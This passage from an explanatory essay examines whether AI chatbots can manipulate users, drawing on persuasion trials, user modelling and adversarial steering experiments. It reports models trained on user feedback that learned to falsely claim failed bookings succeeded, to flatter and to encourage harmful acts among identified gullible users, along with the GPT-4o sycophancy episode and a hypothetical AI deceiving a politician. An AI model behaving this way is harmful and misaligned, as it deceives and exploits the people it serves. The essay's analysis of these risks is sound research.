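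Hugo Mercier, one of the co-authors, developed the idea in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). Mercier thinks exhausted or distracted people are harder to persuade, though many imagine they will believe anything. Our checks allow us to accept surprising claims from others, so a person who can't use them falls back on what they already think. This would help explain why hunger and exhaustion produced so few converts in the prison camps. He thinks propaganda works best when it tells people what they were already inclined to believe.

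Barnes makes a related point in *Risks from AI persuasion*. Our ancestors gained by manipulating others and by resisting manipulation, so there should be few easy tricks left to find. The CIA's MKUltra programme looked for extreme methods of mind control without much success, though Barnes suspects it was badly run. People have long been able to fake photographs, and this hasn't done much harm. Only about 5 percent of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017, which would be surprising if a short message could easily change a mind.

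However, vigilance is meant to let people believe trustworthy speakers. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a 2026 post, argues that it is a mistake to picture AI persuasion as a sales pitch. It gives the hypothetical example of a busy politician whose AI has given excellent advice for months. Once, she ignored its warning about a bill, and the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. When the AI later tells her that a longtime adviser is undermining her, she has good reason to believe it. Her staff use the same AI, so their reports agree with it, and when she asks it for arguments against the claim, it gives her the weakest ones available.

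The post assumes an AI that is trying to deceive her, which goes well beyond a chatbot that has learned what people like to hear. But trust in either one would build up in the same way, because it comes from good advice. The post also concedes to sceptics that such an AI probably couldn't convince anyone that 1 + 1 = 3, and that a rival AI might expose the lie, though people might not know which of the two to believe.

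Evolved defences may also work better against human speakers than against machines. A human liar usually gets one attempt, and he loses his reputation if it fails. A system that can test messages on a simulation of the listener makes its failed attempts in private. Suppose, for illustration, that a listener accepts 5 percent of bad arguments, and that the simulation passes 60 percent of the ones he would accept and, by mistake, 10 percent of the ones he would reject. The real listener then accepts 24 percent of the arguments that pass the simulation. That is nearly five times the original rate, even with a fairly poor simulation, though he still rejects about three in four.

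Repetition can weaken the defences too. An interview in Psychiatric Times (2026) describes the "illusory truth effect", in which people find claims more believable when they hear them repeatedly, even if they know the claims are false. In the same interview, a psychiatrist warns that chatbots combine enormous reach with individual profiles of users, who tend to accept what they are told. The warning is an opinion rather than a measurement, and many users do argue with their chatbots.

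### What a conversation does not reveal

A person's reaction to a message depends on how they slept, who else is in the room and what happened at work. A chatbot usually knows none of this. Even detailed data about a person may predict little. Matthew Salganik and colleagues (2020) invited researchers to predict how several thousand children and their families were doing, using data collected since the children's birth. The 160 teams had nearly 13,000 variables, but their best models were not very accurate and only slightly outperformed a simple one with four variables.

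Steering someone is easier than predicting their life, because it only requires comparing messages. If bad sleep makes Anna equally grumpy about all fifty messages, it doesn't change which one works best. Facts the AI doesn't know protect her only when they change which message works best, for example if her dog ran away this morning.

A rough formula shows how much protection this gives. Let σ be the standard deviation of the candidates' true effects on a person, and let ρ be the correlation between the predicted effects and the true ones. If both follow a bell curve, choosing the best-looking of n candidates improves on a random choice by an average of

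gain = ρ × σ × Eₙ

where Eₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve, about 1.63 for twelve. Suppose σ is 4 points on a 100-point opinion scale. A perfect predictor then gains 6.5 points, and one with a correlation of only 0.3 gains about 2. Poor prediction makes steering weaker in proportion, but it doesn't make it impossible.

The effect of a conversation with an AI can also fade as people talk to others. A friend may laugh at the idea, or a doctor may correct it. Suppose each weekly chat moves someone's opinion by d points in the same direction, and a fraction k of the accumulated shift disappears before the next chat. The shift levels off at d ÷ k, where the weekly loss equals the weekly gain. If d is 1 point, the limit is 2 points when half the shift fades each week and 10 points when a tenth does.

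Sceptics expect the effect of persuasion to fade quickly because people have friends, newspapers and their own experiences. Those who worry expect people to be exposed to it more often than once a week. Barnes points out that a persuader doesn't need to change anyone permanently, as long as the person comes back before the effect wears off. Barnes also compares the influence of a long-term AI companion to that of a charismatic, opinionated spouse, which is hard to measure but probably much greater than that of a stranger at the door.

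### What sceptics deny and what they can grant

In the terms of Armstrong's *Hacking humans*, the evidence from Korea is strongest against the idea that talk could turn an ordinary person into an extension of someone else. It is weaker evidence against the idea that talk could change a person's values, since a few of Schein's subjects came home with different ones. It is hardly any evidence against the idea that talk could get people to do particular things, because most of the prisoners collaborated at some point while keeping their opinions.

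Sceptics can therefore accept the modest shifts in political opinions that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, slow changes over years of use, and large effects on some vulnerable people. Schein and colleagues thought that prisoners were easier to influence if they were prone to guilt, had no cause or group to belong to, or tended to comply with authority. Someone with few friends is also less likely to hear a second opinion, so a chatbot's influence on them may fade more slowly.

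Small effects can matter a great deal to whoever runs the chatbot. If the hospital's chatbot raised the share of patients who book a knee operation from 50 to 52 percent, nearly all the patients could truthfully say that it hadn't changed their decision. Among a million patients, that would still mean 20,000 more operations.

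## Whether knowing a person better gives more power over them

The hospital's chatbot might raise bookings by more than two points if it had a more accurate model of each patient. The gain is ρ × σ × Eₙ, where ρ is how well the chatbot's predictions match the messages' true effects, σ is how much those effects vary, and Eₙ depends on n, the number of messages it compares.

If predicted and true effects jointly follow a bell curve, a message whose predicted effect is z standard deviations above the mean has an expected true effect ρ × z standard deviations above the mean. The message with the highest predicted effect out of n has a z of about Eₙ, so its expected true effect is ρ × Eₙ standard deviations, or ρ × σ × Eₙ points, above the mean.

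With 100 candidate messages, Eₙ is about 2.5, so the gain is 0.5σ when ρ is 0.2 and 2.3σ when ρ is 0.9. Writing more candidates can't make up for poor predictions. With 10,000 candidates, Eₙ is only about 3.9, so a system with a ρ of 0.2 would gain about 0.8σ, roughly a third of what a system with a ρ of 0.9 gains from 100.

### What is left for personal knowledge to add

A message can work on Anna because it works on most patients or because of something particular to her. The variation in the messages' effects therefore has two parts:

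σ² = σ_c² + σ_p²

The common part, σ_c, is how much the messages differ in their average effect on everybody. The personal part, σ_p, is how much they differ in their extra effect on Anna. The hospital can learn the common part by testing messages on other patients, so personalisation can add only the personal part.

Knowing the individual also adds less than one might expect, because the general and individual parts combine as squares. The table compares a system that perfectly predicts what works in general with one that perfectly predicts what works on Anna.

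| Share of the variance that is personal | Gain from general knowledge alone | Extra gain from also knowing Anna perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.89 × σ × Eₙ | 12% more |
| 50% | 0.71 × σ × Eₙ | 41% more |
| 80% | 0.45 × σ × Eₙ | 124% more |

Even complete knowledge of Anna would give the hospital only slightly more influence over her if people respond to messages in much the same way, but it would more than double that influence if they respond very differently. The mathematics doesn't determine which is closer to the truth, so we have to look at experiments.

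### An adversary trained on imitations of people

Some of the most direct evidence comes from simple games. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a neural network to imitate people's choices in a game, using records of their play. Because training an adversary directly on people would have taken far too long, they trained a second network to steer the first towards choices the researchers had picked. They then tested this adversary on real participants.

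In two of the three games, the imitation network kept running while a real person played, updating its internal state after each of the person's choices. The adversary used that state to choose its next action. The state is a user model, since it summarises what the person has done so far and predicts what they will do next.

Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues had developed the imitation method in *Models that learn how humans learn* (2019) with 101 people, about a third of them healthy, a third with depression and a third with bipolar disorder. The participants pressed one of two buttons to win chocolates or crackers. For each person, the researchers trained a network on the rest of that person's group, then used it to predict that person's choices. The network's predictions were better than those of the standard learning models, which assume that people stick with a button that has just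 given a reward. The healthy and depressed participants were more likely to switch after a reward. So a network can learn to predict someone fairly well from strangers' data, and refusing to contribute one's own data to training offers limited protection.

In the first of the adversary's games, people chose repeatedly between a square on the left and one on the right, and saw a smiley face when a choice earned them a cent. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether each square would pay. It had to place exactly 25 rewards on each side over the game, so it couldn't just make one side better. Even so, the 157 participants chose the side it was steering them toward 70 percent of the time.

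The adversary placed the target side's rewards where people were likely to find them and the other side's rewards where people were likely to miss them. It often began with a run of rewards on the target side. Once someone had settled there, it used up the other side's rewards while they weren't choosing that side. Some people tried the other side once, found nothing and went back, and the adversary then put a reward on the side they had just left. Every smiley face was genuine, but people still got a false picture of the two sides because the adversary controlled which evidence they saw.

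In the second game, people had to press the space bar when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols, and it had no information about the individual player. The 139 participants made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The whole increase therefore came from general knowledge of how attention lapses.

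The third was a ten-round trust game. In each round, a person received 20 units of money and could send some to a trustee. The amount sent was tripled, and the trustee could return any part of it. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible repaid generously in the early rounds, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more from its 209 partners than a trustee that repaid at random did. A second adversary, trained to make both players' earnings equal, left a smaller gap between them than the random trustee did. The same method can therefore serve or exploit a person, depending on the training objective.

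The games differ greatly from a conversation about a knee operation. The players earned between 40 cents and a few dollars, so they had little at stake. The adversary decided the result of every choice, while a chatbot controls only its own messages. And unlike the chatbot in the job example, which gets no credit for later effects, the adversaries were trained to score well over a whole game, so they could give up something early to gain more later.

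The real players in the first game were harder to steer than the imitation, which chose the target side 76.4 percent of the time. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest this may be because they recruited different people for training and testing. They also warn that an adversary can push a person into situations absent from the imitation's training data, where its predictions are poor.

### A hand-written rule that did about as well

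The 70 percent result came from a detailed model of people, but a much simpler method reached almost the same figure. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, describe the winner of an international competition that used the same kind of game, with 100 choices and 25 rewards on each side. They wrote their rule by hand, starting from the idea that people are drawn to patterns, and used no network trained to imitate people.

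The rule gives rewards on the target side at regular intervals, which slowly lengthen. If a player tries the other side, these rewards stop and resume only after the player comes back and stays. The rule mostly hides the other side's rewards when a player seems committed to the target side. The 262 people who played against it chose the target side 69.8 percent of the time. Favoring that side cost them money, since players who divided their choices roughly evenly found about 28 rewards and the others found 24.6.

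An approach based on one good idea about people in general did about as well as the adversary, which weakens the argument that the adversary succeeded because it modelled people in detail. However, the two were not tested head-to-head, and the two groups of players may have differed.

The rule does adjust to each player's choices, though. A competing schedule that fixed all its rewards in advance did roughly five points worse. On those figures, about 15 of the 20 points above an even split were available without observing the player, and observing the player added about five. This division is rough because the two entries also used different ideas, but it fits the case in which the part that depends on the individual is fairly small.

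A wrong model can also be worse than common sense. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* reports simulations of the game with an artificial player that follows a known learning rule. A schedule designed by common sense got the player to choose the target side 55 percent of the time. A schedule optimised for the player's learning rule reached 64 percent, and one optimised for a different rule reached only 53 percent. In the formula's terms, the designer of that last schedule searched an enormous number of candidates with a ρ close to zero.

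Steering is harder outside such games. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of nudges in which the average effect, after allowing for unpublished failures, was only 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 1.16 for their own rule. The obvious explanation is that the rule had more control, since it determined what happened after each of 100 choices, while a nudge typically changes one form or letter. A chatbot that somebody consults every day has more control than a nudge but less than the rule.

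### What a chatbot can tell about a person

A chatbot has no rewards to hide, so it has to predict how people react to sentences. It might do this by inferring what kind of person it is dealing with. According to research by Peters and Matz, cited in *I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2025), language models can infer the psychological dispositions of social media users. Researchers know less about what chatbots represent internally, because the probes that seemed to read users' traits from a model's activations did no better than a classifier that used only the wording of the conversations.

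Chatbots can also learn about people in ways that older advertising could not. Jones and Bergen (2024) point out in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* that chatbots can ask questions, store the answers, and hold back an argument until they have enough information to present it well. Developers could also use language models to simulate parts of the population and test messages on these "digital focus groups".

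But knowing that a user is anxious helps a chatbot steer them only if anxious people respond best to different messages from everyone else, and the chatbot can tell which ones. Dönmez and Falenska's experiment also shows that a model can respond in a way that may persuade someone without having a profile of them. They had three older language models answer posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The models saw only the post, but their replies still tended to match its social tone, for example by meeting conflict with conflict. In human discussions, this kind of matching makes a change of mind more likely.

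In 83 percent of cases, crowdworkers judged the AI reply more likely to change the writer's view than a human reply that had actually changed it. The writers never saw the AI replies, so the crowdworkers were guessing. Nearly all the AI replies expressed trust in the writer, often with a phrase such as "I understand your perspective". Human replies that had changed someone's mind rarely did. A phrase like this may make readers feel understood, but an AI can send it to everyone without knowing anything about them.

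For *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the US and UK ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness. In some conversations, the researchers had given the chatbot a hidden incentive that was either harmful, such as making the user dependent on it, or in the user's interest. Participants rated their belief in a related statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

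The researchers then asked four language models to predict the participants' final ratings from the finished conversations and the initial ratings. They repeated the test with a profile of each participant that covered age, work, hobbies, income, personality, moral values and life goals. The table shows the correlations between the predicted and actual changes in belief.

| Model | Without the profile | With the profile |
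|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.460 | 0.453 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.436 | 0.430 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0.409 | 0.410 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.384 | 0.424 |

Only DeepSeek improved noticeably. A correlation of 0.46 is also modest. GPT-4o's typical error was about 20 points, compared with about 22 for guessing the average change for everybody. These are not the newest models, and a model trained for the task might do better.

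We also can't use these correlations as ρ in the formula, because they come from comparing different people after their conversations ended. Suppose a model has learned that undecided people change their minds more than certain ones. It will predict quite well who changes, but that won't help it choose between two messages for the same undecided person. The models also used participants' replies to the chatbot, whereas a chatbot choosing its next message can't yet see the reply to it. To estimate ρ, we would need predictions about several messages to one person, made before any of them were sent.

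The selector that Hackenburg and colleagues built for political persuasion in 2025 comes closer, since it compared at least 12 replies to the same person at each turn. Its best result was an average gain of 2.32 points. If we treat the whole conversation as a single choice among 12 replies, ρ × σ was about 1.4 points for that result and only about 0.4 points with the commercial models. The 1.4 figure could mean that the selector predicted well but the replies hardly differed, or that it predicted badly but the replies differed a lot.

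### What the persuasion trials found

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports a large persuasive advantage for AI that seems to have little to do with knowing the individual. Across four experiments, persuaders tried to sway 6,923 people in 18,978 conversations. In the experiments on opinions, participants rated a political position on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes.

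AI beat every group of human persuaders tested. It changed opinions by 8.2 points more than randomly chosen laypeople did, and by 5.6 points more than the winners of a persuasion tournament. It beat elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points. The debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours on paid research. In a later experiment, AI beat professional fundraisers by 5.9 points, although they had typically held around 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

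The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool showed them how far each of their conversations had moved the other person and what the AI would have said in their place. The debaters used more facts afterwards but didn't become significantly more persuasive, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared only when the researchers limited it to human speed and length, about 50 words every minute and a half instead of nearly 300 words almost at once.

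That last result suggests that the advantage came largely from making more checkable claims. The slower AI was no worse at understanding people, but it had room for about 12 such claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the unrestricted AI. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. Participants rated the slower AI much lower for strong arguments and for how much they had learned, but only somewhat lower for making them feel understood. The researchers didn't vary the number of claims directly, so something else about long, fast messages may have contributed.

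Some persuaders in the trial also tried to get to know the other person. In 71 percent of the conversations with human persuaders, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than those that relied on facts, though people's descriptions of their own methods are not very reliable.

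In the fourth experiment, AI and professional fundraisers asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers by 6.6 pence. The researchers had told the AI to give concrete facts about what donations achieve. AI persuasion can therefore change what people do with their money, at least with small sums.

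These effects mostly wore off. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The donation experiment had no detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

Direct tests of personalisation, several of which Shen and colleagues summarise, have given mixed results. Matz and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that advertisements fitted to people's psychological traits could be more persuasive. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested political messages of about 200 words and found that personalising them gave mixed gains over generic messages, which already persuaded well. Jones and Bergen also cite research in which targeting gave only a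 limited advantage.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues found that a chatbot given a little demographic information was markedly more persuasive than human opponents in debates. This result can't establish the power of personal data on its own, though it is often taken as evidence for it, because in the later trial AI beat much stronger human persuaders mainly by supplying more information. Measuring the effect of personalisation requires comparing the same chatbot with and without the data.

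In Shen and colleagues' experiment, a harmful hidden incentive roughly doubled the odds that a participant would move towards the harmful belief. They also cite research by Sabour and colleagues (2025) in which a chatbot given only a hidden objective influenced people's choices nearly as much as one also given explicit psychological strategies.

### Why more knowledge has added so little

These results seem to conflict with the formula, in which better predictions always give more influence as long as messages differ in their effects. Several explanations are possible, and they have different implications for the future.

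People may differ little in what persuades them, at least about politics. In the experiments with laypeople and debaters, AI's lead over human persuaders was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 groups compared, which included people of different ages, politics and personalities. The size of the lead clearly varied only with how much people already agreed and how much they knew about the issue. This is decent evidence that one general approach works on nearly everyone, but a different approach for each person might have worked even better.

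A second explanation is that the profiles are too crude. The formula allows for this if we give the common and personal parts separate correlations, ρ_c and ρ_p. A system that combines its predictions sensibly then gains

gain = Eₙ × √(ρ_c²σ_c² + ρ_p²σ_p²)

Suppose both σ_c and σ_p are 3 points, the system chooses among 12 messages, and its general predictions have a correlation of 0.6. Without any personal knowledge, it gains 2.9 points. A questionnaire that lets it predict the personal part with a correlation of 0.2 raises the gain to 3.1 points, a difference that hardly any trial could detect. If years of conversation raised that correlation to 0.8, the gain would be 4.9 points, about two-thirds more than with no personal knowledge. If this explanation is right, we can learn very little about a chatbot that has known someone for years from disappointing trials with short questionnaires.

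The third possibility is that the conversation already reveals most of what a persuader needs. Someone who objects to a policy because of its cost usually says so, and the AI can answer that objection without knowing their age or how neurotic they are. This may be why Shen and colleagues' models, which had the whole conversation, gained little from the profile. A chatbot without a profile still builds a user model from the last few messages. Comparing a chatbot with and without a profile therefore measures the value of the profile, which may be much smaller than the value of knowing the person.

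The chatbots may also have used the profiles badly. Telling a language model that somebody is an introverted nurse will probably get it to mention nursing, whether or not this makes the message more effective. In Shen and colleagues' study, annotators rated the personalised conversations they checked at 3.83 out of 5 for personalisation and the generic ones at 2.00. The text evidently sounded personal, but that doesn't show the chatbot chose what would work best on each person.

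Finally, personalisation may work unusually poorly in politics. Most people considering a tax policy will hear similar arguments about jobs and fairness. The reasons for taking a job in another city vary much more, and can include a late father, a sick child or a recent divorce. In the job example, whose numbers are fictional, the personal fact accounted for 15 of the 35 points by which acceptance rose. The share due to personal facts could well be larger for decisions like this than for the policies in most trials.

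Crude profiles and the information already in the conversation seem to explain most of the conflict. Both explanations fit Shen and colleagues' results, and neither requires people to be nearly alike. Either way, the influence that trials have measured so far comes mostly from techniques that work on people in general, such as sending 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, which a persuader can do without knowing the person. Limiting user models would therefore do little to reduce it.

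The evidence is weakest for long-term relationships with an AI, the situation that worries people most. The experiments that compared AI with human persuaders used conversations between strangers that typically lasted less than 15 minutes, and the researchers note that messages within existing relationships can be unusually effective. A companion chatbot used for two years has had time to detect which of its messages the user ignored and which changed their plans.

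### A trial that could settle it

A trial could separate general from personal knowledge by keeping everything else the same. One language model would write the same number of candidate replies at every turn in all groups, and only the method of choosing among them would differ:

- In the first group, the system picks a reply at random.
- In the second, it picks the reply that a predictor expects to work on people in general.
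- In the third, the predictor also reads the current conversation.
- In the fourth, it also reads a year of the participant's past chats, which they have agreed to share.
- In the fifth, it reads the current conversation and a year of someone else's chats.

Comparing the second group with the first would show how much general knowledge helps, and comparing the fourth with the third would show how much long acquaintance adds to a single conversation. The fifth group is a control, because giving the predictor a year of anyone's chats could change the replies. If the fourth group did no better than the fifth, accurate knowledge of the person would have added nothing.

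The researchers should also have the predictor score every candidate reply and sometimes send a rejected one at random. That would let them estimate ρ and σ directly. They can't send all twelve replies to the same person, because the first would change how the person reads the second, so they would need to estimate the common and personal parts from many people and many choices.

Such a trial would have to be large. By a common rule of thumb, each group needs about 16 × (s ÷ d)² people for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of d points, where s is the standard deviation of the outcome. If s is 20 points, a little less than in Shen and colleagues' study, each group would need about 1,600 people to detect a difference of 2 points and about 25,600 to detect half a point. Shen and colleagues had around 170 people in each of six groups, which was enough for their purposes but far too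 few to detect a small effect of personalisation.

The choice should be personal, since policy questions may hide the effect. It should matter little enough that nobody gets hurt if the system talks them into the wrong option, such as which of two free evening courses to take. The researchers could then check months later whether people had finished the course and were still glad they chose it. Recruitment might be the hardest part. People willing to give a year of private conversations to a system that is trying to persuade them are probably more trusting than most, so their results might overstate how easily it could steer everyone else.

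## Whether training teaches manipulation without a plan

Even if such a trial found that long acquaintance makes a chatbot more persuasive, ordinary training might not lead chatbots to use that power. A thumbs-up can reward a reply for changing the user's state of mind, as the derivation for the job example showed, but that reward has no effect until the system finds it. Krueger and colleagues distinguish between incentives that are present, those a learner can detect, and those it *pursues* by behaving in the rewarded way. Evidence that people like flattery, for example, shows only that an incentive is present.

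### Recommender systems that shifted their own users

In one of Krueger and colleagues' tests, a learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now and raises its reward in the next round by a full point. A learner rewarded only for the current round should therefore always defect, and ordinary learners nearly always did. But Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the reward each action brings, cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time in three runs out of five, even though it gave future rewards no weight.

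This took no foresight. The learner usually repeated its last move, so it mostly saw cooperation after cooperation, with a reward of 0, and defection after defection, with a reward of −0.5. Cooperating looked about as good as defecting because the learner credited the current move with a bonus that came from the previous one. Something similar could happen to a chatbot that flatters a user every day. Yesterday's flattery may have put the user in a generous mood, but training that scores only today's reply will credit the effect to today's flattery.

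Krueger and colleagues also simulated a small news site. They assumed that showing someone an article increases their interest in its topic, and that people who like what they see visit more often, so users drifted under every recommender. They drifted faster, and their interests changed more overall, when an outer process repeatedly selected among 20 recommenders. This extra drift appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60 percent accurate, so a less accurate recommender could have passed a safety test that a more accurate one would fail.

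*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* describes a strategy that looks more deliberate. Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated five users with different politics and a recommender that could show them left-wing, centrist or right-wing articles. The most left-wing user began with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance of clicking on any other. Drawing loosely on studies of social media, Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that seeing articles from the opposing side makes people more likely to click on their own side's, up to a 75 percent chance.

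The recommender made 30 recommendations to each user and was trained on the total number of clicks. It learned to use roughly the first quarter of the recommendations to find out the user's position, and the second quarter to show mostly articles the user disliked. It then returned to articles from the user's own side, which got extra clicks. It did this to every user except the centrist.

A rough calculation shows why this increases total clicks. Suppose seven opposing articles are enough to raise the left-wing user from 40 percent to the limit of 75 percent. The recommender loses about 0.3 clicks on each of them, or 2.1 in total, and then gains 0.35 on each of the last 15 recommendations, or 5.25 in total. Training only on the next click would not have rewarded showing the opposing articles.

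Both simulations assume the effect on users that the system then exploits. They provide good evidence that a learning system can find such an effect, but very little that real users respond this way.

### A chatbot trained on simulated thumbs-up

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment with language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open chatbot that Meta had already trained for safety. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The experiment had four settings, which covered 28 kinds of situation and about 128,000 opening prompts.

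| Setting | What the simulated user does | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and likes encouragement | Encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | Can't see that the booking tool has failed, and dislikes hearing about errors | Claim that the booking went through, or question whether the trip is a good idea |
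| Advice on a first harmful act | Is unsure whether to try smoking, for example, and rates the chat higher after trying it | Leave out the drawbacks and nudge the user towards it |
| Political questions | Reveals an opinion and likes agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, learns from separate good and bad examples, so it can use a thumbs-up on one reply without a second reply for comparison. In each round, the chatbot talked to the simulated users, and the researchers trained it on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations. Before training, it almost always behaved well, except in some of the advice conversations and in its habit of agreeing about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models,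 the largest of which is about three times the size of the Llama model.

The therapy and political conversations ended after a single reply from the chatbot, so there was no later reward to plan for. These two settings closely match the job example. Conversations in the other two settings lasted two replies. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and the chatbot behaved no worse than it had with one or two. They attribute this to their training method and expect better methods to make longer conversations more dangerous.

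### The two users in a hundred

Not everyone who talks to a chatbot about drugs probably wants encouragement to use them, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into "gameable" users, who rewarded harmful encouragement, and others, who rewarded good advice. The background text described the gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to identify them. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It could identify them from other differences in the background text, even when the text didn't say they were gullible. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no change from the original model, because they contained nothing that triggered the behaviour. Filtering the training data and adding safety training did not reliably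 fix the problem.

The user model in this experiment could be very simple, because the chatbot only had to learn which kind of description went with which kind of rating, and the researchers had written descriptions that separated the two groups well. Real people give weaker clues. Suppose a harmful reply earns one point from a gameable user and loses one from anybody else. Sending it to everyone who shows a particular clue then gains points overall only if more than half of them are gameable. If gameable users are 2 percent of the population, the clue has to be more than 49 times as common among them as among other people. A clue that appears in 90 percent of gameable users meets that threshold if it appears in 1 percent of other people, but not if it appears in 5 percent.

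That standard is hard to meet for something like age or job, but perhaps not in an intimate conversation. Someone who writes that the chatbot is the only one who understands them has given a strong clue, and may give several more.

Williams and colleagues also let a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before it answered. It nearly always justified the harmful reply as good for the user, sometimes while stating openly that it would manipulate them. This reasoning may not be evidence of a plan, because the training had never used written reasoning and such text may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. The researchers called the justifications "motivated reasoning" and drew no firm conclusion about intent.

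All the users in these experiments were simulated, so the results can't show how many real people would reward a harmful reply. Williams and colleagues call the feedback in the advice setting unrealistic. The experiments do show that if even a few people reward harmful replies and can be identified from what they write, a simple training method can find them. This condition seems quite plausible for therapy talk and nearly certain for bookings, because people can't mark down an error they can't see.

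### Training on real people's reactions

Testing this on real users would be expensive, and testing it on people tempted by drugs would be unethical, so researchers have used less dangerous tasks. Williams and colleagues cite work from the same year by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led language models to mislead the people who checked their answers to factual and coding questions. Those people were real, but they were judging correctness, and the models had no information about them as individuals.

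In Meta's experiment with ordinary users of a live product, training a chatbot on predicted heart reactions made it say "bye" more often. Perhaps the goodbyes led people to wrap up and leave a heart. If so, this is a small, harmless case of a chatbot learning to bring about the situation in which people rate it well. But the goodbyes may only have accompanied other features of replies that people liked.

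Companies that train on how long people stay have the opposite incentive. Williams and colleagues say that the company behind the companion app Chai has described training its chatbots for engagement. They also say that some of the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do something very harmful happened on platforms known to train on user feedback, and suggest that the training could have contributed. Their suspicion is reasonable, but few companies publish how they train their chatbots, so we can't tell whether such cases are rarer on platforms that don't use feedback.

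### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind most ChatGPT conversations at the time, and began to withdraw it three days later. In its account of what went wrong, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company said that the new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI believed that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It thought the user feedback had probably made flattery worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable replies. Users' reactions also influenced the decision to release the update. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI's launch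 checks included no specific test for flattery. The launch decision therefore worked a little like the outer process in Krueger and colleagues' simulation.

Among deployed systems, this is the clearest case of user feedback unintentionally helping to make a chatbot worse for its users. However, the update combined several changes, and OpenAI did not publish a comparison with the same update without the thumbs-up data. Flattery can also earn a thumbs-up because people enjoy it, without first changing what they believe or want. The episode therefore shows that training made the chatbot more agreeable. A learned incentive to influence users is a plausible part of the explanation, but the published account can't establish it.

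After OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, users campaigned to bring it back. The campaign is evidence that GPT-4o had made some users very attached to it. Some of them may have had good reasons, such as finding it kinder or more attentive than its replacement. Some people saw the campaign as the model resisting its own shutdown through the users it had won over, but attachment is enough to explain it, since people also campaign to save a café they like.

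### What Claude's users approved of

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations that members of the public had with the chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. Claude is made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. The study looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could leave someone with false beliefs, or that the person handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot. Another copy of Claude rated the conversations, so that nobody had to read private ones. More than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so it could still have mixed up many mild and moderate cases.

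Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 5 percent about health, and less than 1 percent about software, which was the most common topic. Sharma and colleagues also found signs that harm had already happened. In 0.048 percent of conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018 percent they had done something that didn't reflect their own values. Some had sent a message Claude wrote for them and immediately regretted it, with "it wasn't me" a typical comment. These figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets a message may never come back to tell the chatbot.

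Claude rarely invented the false beliefs. Usually the user suggested one, such as that their colleagues were spying on them, and asked whether they were right. Claude agreed emphatically, and the user built on its answer. In conversations about moral judgements, nearly all users had asked for a verdict.

Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. This matters most if the comparison is with other conversations on the same topic, because people may give more generous ratings after talking about a break-up than after fixing a bug. In a separate test with invented prompts, a preference model, which scores replies during training, sometimes favoured the more disempowering reply, even though its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones.

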